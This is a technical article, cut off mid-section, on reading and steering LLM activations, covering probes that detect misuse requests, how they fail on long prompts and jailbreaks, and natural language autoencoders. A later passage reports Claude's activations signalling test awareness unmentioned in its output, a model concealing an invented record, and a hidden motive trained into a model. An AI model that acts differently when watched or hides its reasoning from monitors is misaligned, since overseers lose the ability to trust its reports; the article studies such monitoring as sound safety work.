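# Real-time monitoring and steering of internal activations in large language models

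## What a model computes for each token, and where it can be read or changed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network has dozens of layers, and each layer produces vectors of numbers called activations. Whoever runs the model can read the activations while it writes its answer, for instance to detect a harmful request. Researchers call this monitoring or probing. Whoever runs the model can also change the activations before the next layer runs, which changes the text that follows. Researchers call this steering.

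### One token's way through the network

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer in a way that later work on steering adopted. Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters (learned weights), is a convenient example because its dimensions are listed in *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to running large models.

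The model looks the token up in an embedding table and gets a vector of 5,120 numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum with one vector per token. In the first layer an attention block takes the stream as input, computes another 5,120 numbers and adds them to it. A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, does the same with the result. Thirty-nine more layers repeat this. At the end a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out the rescaling at the entrance to each block, layer $l$ computes

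$$x'_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x'_l),$$

and the output is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U x_L)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $x_L$ the stream after the last layer.

Only attention moves information between tokens. Each of the 40 attention heads in a layer takes a weighted mix of information from the streams of the tokens so far and writes it into the current token's stream. By the middle layers, the vector at the last word of a letter can carry information about the whole letter. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 13,824 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and maps the result back to 5,120 numbers.

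Elhage and colleagues point out that because the stream is a sum, whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. A vector that an engineer adds after layer 15 therefore reaches all the later layers as if layer 15 had computed it. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's output. A single coordinate has no particular reason to mean anything, so people look for directions that run across all the coordinates. Single MLP neurons are a more natural unit than coordinates, since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

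A hook is a piece of code attached to a point in this computation, where it reads or changes what passes through.

| Where the hook sits | What passes through | Size per token in Llama 2 13B | Where a change enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, between layers | The embedding plus everything added so far | 5,120 numbers | All later layers |
| One attention head | What that head collected from the tokens so far | 128 numbers | The stream, through the head's output matrix |
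| Attention output | The sum over 40 heads | 5,120 numbers | The same layer's MLP and all later layers |
| MLP output | What the MLP is about to add | 5,120 numbers | All later layers |
| One MLP neuron | A single value | 1 of 13,824 | The stream, along that neuron's fixed output direction |

*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 published methods for monitoring and steering and finds that eight hook locations per layer cover them all. Most of the methods work just after the MLP. Some read activations, some change them, and some change them only if an earlier reading meets a condition. Because the layers run in order, a reading at layer 12 can trigger a change at layers 15 to 23 in the same pass, but not at layer 10, which has already run.

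### Prefill, decode and the time between two tokens

A model serves a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it produces the answer, normally one token per pass, because each new token depends on the one before.

At every step, attention needs two vectors for each earlier token in each layer: a key, which is used to compute how much weight the token gets, and a value, which holds what the head copies from it. Serving software stores both in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the cache's size as $2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$ bytes for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads of dimension $D$, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. A model like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 such heads of dimension 128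 and 2 bytes per number, needs 320 KiB per token. A single request of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 40 GiB, half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU.

The cache holds only keys and values. The software soon overwrites the residual-stream vectors that produced them, so a monitor has to read those vectors as the model computes them. Steering can affect later tokens even after it is switched off, because the layers above the hook compute keys and values from the altered stream and later tokens still attend to them. Servers also reuse cached text across requests. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on cache storage, describes how a server skips prefill for the start of a new prompt if that text is already in the cache. A monitor that needs the activations of those tokens can't read them, because the server doesn't recompute them.

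Decode is slow for a reason that has little to do with arithmetic. The GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory for every step, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arithmetic units as sitting idle meanwhile, since the weights fetched for one token serve only once before the next step. Serving many requests together spreads the cost of fetching weights, but each request brings its own cache to read. For small batches, How To Scale Your Model gives a lower bound on the time of one step:

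$$t_{\min} = \frac{\text{batch size} \times \text{KV cache per request} + \text{size of the weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

For a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context, the bound is 2.5 milliseconds for 4 requests at once. With 256 requests, the time spent on arithmetic also starts to matter, and the estimate rises to 21 milliseconds. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that a single H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory once. Speculative decoding, which produces several tokens in one pass of the large model, can double the speed.

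Operators track two delays. Time to first token is the wait before an answer starts, most of which is spent on prefill. Inter-token latency is the wait between tokens during decode. The industry benchmark MLPerf sets acceptable limits for both. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the interactive test requires a first token within 2 seconds and then at most 15 milliseconds per token, while the looser server test allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds (MLCommons, 2026). A monitor that delayed every step by one millisecond would take up a fifteenth of the interactive test's per-token limit and add 1.25 seconds to an answer of 1,250 tokens, the benchmark's average.

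Monitoring can add very little computation. Comparing one activation in Llama 2 13B with one direction takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations, while the model performs about 26 billion to process the same token. The overhead comes from moving numbers off the GPU, waiting for another processor to respond, and interrupting the optimised sequence of GPU operations.

### Concepts as directions

Most monitoring and steering relies on an idea called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. It goes back to word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) stated it for features inside a network, and in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) the researcher Chris Olah divided it into two claims. One is that features add up: if a text is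 formal and about medicine, its activation contains the formality direction plus the medicine direction. The other is that intensity is length, so a very formal text has a larger component along the formality direction than a slightly formal one. As a formula,

$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where $h$ is the activation, $b$ a constant offset, each $d_i$ a direction of length 1 and each $a_i$ the intensity of that feature.

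In this picture, a model has far more features than dimensions, though it uses only a small fraction of them at a time (*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, 2025). That many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap. Suppose the formality and medicine directions have a dot product of 0.1, and a text has formality 3 and medicine 2. With the offset removed, projecting the activation onto the formality direction gives 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2, slightly more than the actual formality of 3. Adding 4 units of formality raises the formality reading to 7.2 as intended, but it also raises the medicine reading from 2.3 to 2.7.

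Researchers disagree about how far to trust the hypothesis, and Olah himself offered his definitions as provisional. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, while the weak one is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They argue that a claim of linearity is definite only once someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the test data. One example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its activations could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but they were 99% accurate at telling the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. A detector may therefore fail because its builder divided the concept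 into different categories from those the network uses.

The linear representation hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between layers and between languages. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a single vector that steers toward four different tasks at four different strengths.

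### Detecting formality and raising it

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to write formal letters. A probe for formality is a small classifier, trained on activations from formal and casual texts, that scores each token. In the simplest case, the score is $\sigma(w \cdot h + c)$, where $h$ is the token's activation, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A steering vector for formality is a vector $v$ that the server adds to the activation during inference, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A sparse feature is one entry in a large dictionary of directions that another network, a sparse autoencoder, learns without labels. If an entry's value rises on formal text, that value can be used to detect formality, and fixing it at a high number should make the letters more formal.

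The same direction in a model's activations can be used both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) extracted concept vectors from labelled prompts and used them for both purposes, steering toward styles such as Shakespearean English. However, a direction that detects a concept well is not generally guaranteed to steer well. As Lee and colleagues present it, the theory linking detection and steering covers only the last layer, and most hooks are placed at earlier layers.

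Probes are the older of these tools. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the activations at each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because they measure the model without influencing it. Steering of language models took its present form in 2023, after earlier methods that had to compute gradients for each text or each vector. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shifted the outputs of selected attention heads toward truthful answers. Two months later, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which adds the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to the residual stream.

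A filter on the output text can check only tokens the model has already chosen. A probe can give its score at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, and may pick up information that never reaches the text. Li and colleagues compared how accurately probes classified answers as true or false with how accurately the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and found a 40% gap. The gap suggests that the model has information it doesn't use in its answers, but it isn't a clean measure of that information, because a true-or-false classifier can reach 50% by guessing and writing a true answer is a different task.

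Retraining changes the weights, so it affects every request the model serves. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an operator can set its strength separately for each request or turn it off. Steering can also require very little data. Li and colleagues found their directions with as few as 40 samples, and Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts.

Reading or changing activations requires access to the running model. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own machines has that access, and so does a provider such as Google, which has put probes to detect misuse into its Gemini service, according to Blum and colleagues. A customer who sends prompts to a hosted model and gets only text back can do neither unless the provider offers that feature.

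## Training a detector that scores activations token by token

To train a probe, a developer collects text with and without the target property, runs it through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier to them without changing the model's weights. The classifier scores each token, so the developer also needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict.

*Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on software for probing models on a live server, includes a small example of training probes to detect toxic comments. The data are 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic according to crowd ratings. The example uses 70% for training, 15% for choosing which version of the probe to keep and 15% for the final test. A separate logistic regression for each of five layers learns to distinguish toxic comments from the rest using GPT-2's residual stream at the last token. The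 software saves each probe with a record of its layer, activation type and token position. Without that record, a user could easily attach a probe to the wrong layer, where it would still produce scores without an error message because the vectors have the same length.

### From labelled text to a linear probe

A detector meant for real traffic needs more and harder training text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all the prompts, following a list of permitted and restricted content. The team then varied the prompts by translating them, putting them into cipher or wrapping them in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In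 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless examples include "hard negatives", such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. Without such examples, a probe can do well in training by detecting the topic of computer security, regardless of what the user wants.

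Activations take up far more space than text. If a model's vectors have 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, one layer yields 8 KB per token. At 1,000 tokens per prompt, 70,000 prompts would fill about 570 GB for one layer and 18 TB for 32 layers. Kramár and colleagues, who probe a single layer, recommend saving the activations to disk because this lets them try many probes quickly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who probe every layer in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found it more efficient to run the text through the model again during training than to move that much data in and out of storage.

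For the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, a linear probe like the one for formality computes

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

The score $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and a positive logit means a probability above one half. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the binary cross-entropy

$$\ell(z, y) = -y \log \sigma(z) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(z)),$$

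where $y$ is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. If the text is harmful, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3. There is an even simpler probe among those compared in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). It averages the activations of each class and checks which of the two averages a new activation resembles more, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

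A linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 billion. A linear probe that reads all 32 layers of such a model takes 262,000 operations per token, or one 60,000th of what the model itself takes.

### Turning many scores into one verdict

The label in the training data usually covers a whole prompt or conversation, while the probe scores each token. A conversation labelled harmful may contain thousands of harmless tokens. Mean pooling ignores the problem and averages:

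$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot h_t + b.$$

Since the probe is linear, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The builder can therefore store one vector per prompt, which reduces the 570 GB in the example above to 570 MB. But a short harmful passage in a long prompt hardly changes the average.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept the cheap training on averages but changed what happens at inference. Their probe scores each token separately, smooths the scores with an exponential moving average and takes the highest value the average reaches:

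$$m_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t m_t.$$

They used $\alpha = 0.5$, which worked best in preliminary experiments.

Suppose a probe scores ten tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the alarm threshold is 0.6. The mean is 0.33, so mean pooling raises no alarm. The moving average is 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.18. It crosses the threshold at the sixth token, one token after the harmful stretch begins. The plain maximum, 0.9, crosses it at the fifth. The table also covers the same three high scores in a text of 100 tokens, and a ten-token text with one stray score of 0.9 and nothing else above 0.1.

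| Rule | Three high scores in 10 tokens | Three high scores in 100 tokens | One stray high score in 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Highest moving average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Highest mean of three neighbouring tokens | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If a detector uses the plain maximum of the token scores, a single stray high score sets off a false alarm, and the risk grows with the length of the text. If one harmless token in 10,000 got a high score by accident, about one in ten harmless texts would set off the alarm at 1,000 tokens, and almost all would at 100,000. Smoothing the scores prevents a single stray score from setting off the alarm, but it also delays real alarms slightly.

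Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared their probes with separate language models trained to do the same job. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest of these, which needs 0.6% of the computation of the model it guards. The moving-average probe's performance was between that of classifiers that need 2% and 9%. A third probe read the activation at the last token of a question added to the end of the prompt, which asked whether the text contained harmful biological information. It did about as well as the moving-average probe, but the model has to process the extra tokens.

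They also tried a method between a probe and a separate classifier, in which they retrained only the model's last layer as a detector and reused the model's earlier layers. This did slightly better than a separate classifier with a 25% compute overhead. The jailbreaks in all these comparisons came from people attacking other classifiers, so the ranking might change if attackers tried to fool the probes directly.

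### Letting the probe choose its tokens

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, giving $y_t$. A learned query vector $q$ then determines each token's weight, and a learned value vector $v$ determines its score:

$$A_n = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_t}\,(v \cdot y_t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_t}}.$$

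A probe may have several such heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$, and add up their outputs.

The softmax weights have to sum to 1, so every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. It looks as if the server would have to keep all the activations and recompute the sum at each step. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't, because the query stays the same and a token's unnormalised weight $e^{q \cdot y_t}$ never changes. The server keeps only the current average $A_n$ and the total weight so far, $Z_n$. When token $n+1$ arrives, it computes

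$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta\,(v \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n).$$

If the average is 0.2, the total weight is 4, and the new token has weight 1 and score 0.7, then $\beta$ is 1/5 and the average rises to 0.3. The server can then discard the activation. In practice it stores the logarithm of $Z_n$, because the exponentials could otherwise overflow. The server stores only two numbers per head, regardless of the conversation's length.

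An attention probe still computes an average, though, and in a very long prompt thousands of slightly weighted tokens can outweigh a few heavily weighted ones. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed to prevent this, takes the single highest-scoring token for each head $k$:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k} \max_t \,(v_k \cdot y_t).$$

Their other design, the maximum of rolling means, computes the attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest:

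$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{q \cdot y_j}.$$

After training only on short prompts, the ordinary attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, while the rolling version missed 3%. MultiMax missed even fewer but falsely flagged about 8% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1% for the rolling version. The toy example above has the same trade-off.

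Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take maxima over tokens, much like MultiMax. The best design performed about as well as the rolling version.

### Training for an alarm in mid-answer

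These rules classify a text as a whole. A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it has to be right at every token, and a label for the whole conversation is a poor training target for that. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of two conversations that begin with the same harmless passage, only one of which later turns harmful. The harmful conversation is labeled 1 and the other 0. If training applies these labels to every token, the probe receives identical activations for the shared passage, once with each label. Predicting 0.5 then minimizes cross-entropy on that passage, even though it is harmless.

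They changed the training in two ways. First, they average the logits over a sliding window of $M$ tokens, so that one stray token can't decide the outcome:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Second, they weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently takes it to be:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\, \ell(\bar z_t, y), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

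With the temperature $\tau = 1$, which they used, a token with a smoothed logit of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −4. In the conversation that turns harmful, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no increase in the loss, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. In the harmless conversation, the token closest to causing a false alarm gets most of the weight, and training pushes its score down.

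They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and both together reduced it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment they replace the window with a moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. The resulting probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic's production system uses it as the first stage of a cascade.

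The weighted loss still concentrates on a few high-scoring places. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) say this causes false alarms on harmless texts full of sensitive biological terms. Their training objective averages the eight highest-scoring windows and applies the label to that average. This does not require high scores in separate places, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and all eight can contain the same spike. A second term penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, the two changes raised the detection rate by about 36% over earlier streaming probes. The gain nearly vanished on a more general set of high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000 and are labelled by looser criteria.

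The other solution is to make better labels. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) labels parts of a conversation separately. A language model divides each recorded conversation into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and then answers a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. If the answers are inconclusive, the chunk stays unlabelled and serves only as context. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads up to it, so training doesn't penalize the probe for flagging harm during the reasoning. Training applies the weighted loss from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues within each chunk.

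Their probe is also recurrent. It keeps a summary of the conversation and updates it at each token. It has about 350,000 trained parameters and runs on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for another language model reading the text. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the probe also had a new architecture and more than a million labelled chunks to learn from. A 5% flag rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the harmless conversations in this test were hard ones.

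### Which layer, and which training run

Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and found that using fewer layers always gave worse results. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), however, linear probes on all layers did about as well as linear probes on one layer four-fifths of the way up, and using all layers made small neural network probes worse. A probe on 32 layers has 32 times as many weights to fit as a probe on one, so differences in tasks and in the amount of training data may each explain part of the disagreement.

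A detector can also read several layers instead of one or all of them. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Each probe first divides the activation by the typical length of activations at its layer. Reading a different part of the layer may also help. In experiments by He and colleagues, probes on the outputs of attention or MLP blocks consistently outperformed probes on the residual stream. Attention outputs worked best for biology and MLP outputs for chemistry, so a builder would have to test both.

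The random starting point of training also matters, mostly for probes that aren't linear. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random seeds and kept the run with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with a typical run, this lowered their weighted test error by 0.003 in the median case and 0.008 on average. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025, so the design deserves more attention than the seed. The validation data were a poor guide to test performance, so another of the 100 runs often did much better on the test data than the one they had picked. Some of AlphaEvolve's early progress probably also came from lucky seeds, until the team averaged several runs for each design. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains three attention probes and averages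 their scores instead of choosing one.

### Detectors that answer in words

A probe can only detect what its builder thought to label. Some researchers instead train a language model to read activations and describe them. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) built a decoder that answers questions about an activation. To make training data, they gave a model an instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. A stronger model then wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as how the assistant would speak. The 16,732 examples covered goals, personas and facts given in the prompt.

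The decoder starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, insert them at the decoder's input in place of ordinary token vectors, append a question about them and train the decoder to produce the answer. They often leave out the instruction's activations and supply only those of the prompt's question that follows it, because otherwise the decoder could copy the instruction instead of learning to recognise its effect on later tokens.

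In one test, the model was told to play a famous person, and the decoder received only the activations from the user's messages. The decoder identified the person more often than GPT-4, which could read both the messages and the replies. Its lead was 2.7 percentage points on an easy list of people and 18.7 on a list of only scientists. Later decoders of this kind are called activation oracles. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), their training adds yes-or-no questions and prediction of the tokens just before or after the activation.

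A question can give away the answer that the questioner expects, and the training examples need known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor labels. They consist of two models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $d$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error

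$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(d) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(d)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The descriptions account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80% after the reinforcement learning.

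Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt pointed to it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test where Claude might take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions referred to being tested in 16% of runs, although Claude never mentioned it in its output. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12 to 15%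 of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

These percentages are good for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often Claude recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per run and counted the run if at least one description mentioned testing, so reading more tokens would have raised the figures. The descriptions also contain false statements about the text, including invented quotations. Claims are more often right when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. Anyone with the text can check claims about it, but claims about what the model has inferred are harder to check, because the verbalizer is also a language model and can draw conclusions that go beyond the activation. One check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude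 was completing a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse. They made a steering vector from the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions, and the rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

The method currently takes too much compute for continuous monitoring. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 1,250-token answer would take 625,000 tokens from a model as large as the one it monitors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute, and the reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. However, a small change to the model does not always require retraining. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural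 Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models, and the reconstructions got noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how far the information extends across the text. When a model had invented a record and hidden the fact, wider windows made the invention easier to detect, as long as they stayed within the invented passage. A secret word that was detectable mostly at the start of the answer became harder to find each time the window widened. They also reduced false statements in the descriptions by rewarding accurate claims briefly at the end of training, but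 rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague. Even with 256-token windows, a 1,250-token answer would need five descriptions of 500 tokens each, which together are twice as long as the answer.

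## Testing a detector on the traffic it will meet

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held out from the training data. Those examples come from the same source, so they share the training data's incidental patterns. If a language model wrote the harmful prompts and the harmless ones came from chat logs, a probe can tell them apart by writing style, and it will do just as well on the held-out examples. In real traffic, writing style doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones so cleanly. Real traffic also includes kinds of text that the developer never collected, such as a prompt with a whole codebase pasted into it. Researchers call this kind of difference between training data and later traffic a distribution shift.

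### Google's detector for cyberattack requests

The cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built at Google DeepMind cover only prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the model's answers. The training set has just 3,175 examples, none of them long, and the team deliberately made the validation and test data different. Ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, and ordinary validation and test prompts came from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding, but all of the ordinary test prompts did. A threshold that worked only on non-coding prompts would therefore do badly in the test.

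The test also covered harmless questions about security, conversations that turn harmful after several messages, known jailbreaks and very long prompts. The team made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with open-source code. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

To choose the threshold $\tau$, the team minimised a weighted error on the validation data:

$$E(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

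where $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts would affect far more people than there are attackers. Suppose one threshold flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 5% of attacks. With only those two datasets, its weighted error is (50 × 1 + 5 × 5)/55 = 1.36%. A threshold that flags 0.2% and misses 12% gets 1.27% and wins, although it lets through more than twice as many attacks.

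The table gives the main test results. The last column applies the same weighting to all the test data, including sets that the other columns leave out.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% | 6.18% |
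| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% | 36% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 1% | 29% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-means probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16% | 13% | 21% | 2.21% |

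All the probes look usable on short attacks, where the worst misses 14%, but their miss rates on long attacks range from 1% to 99%. A detection rate is also of little use without the false-alarm rate on the same kind of traffic. The moving-average probe catches nearly all the long attacks, but it also flags 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

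A conventional test might have led the team to choose the wrong probe. On a dozen public datasets, where training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-means probe. That experiment used a different model and easier tasks, but its results gave no sign that the attention probe would fail on long prompts.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the cost. The activations of million-token prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to load them in pieces throughout training.

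The paper is inconsistent about whether probes beat language models at this task. According to the text, a variant of the rolling-means probe outperforms all the language models, but in the results table its weighted error is 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. When the team gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe design had an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The language models only answer yes or no, so their decisions stayed the same, but the probe got a new threshold fitted to the new weights. With that threshold, it missed 10% of the long attacks instead of 3%.

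The long-attack figures are also based on few cases. An appendix lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but elsewhere gives 436 as the number left after the team removed those that matched training prompts. Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with a smaller set of 231. If the set was that small, the selected probe missed seven attacks, and its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

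### A good ranking can still give bad alarms

Most papers on probes report a number called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

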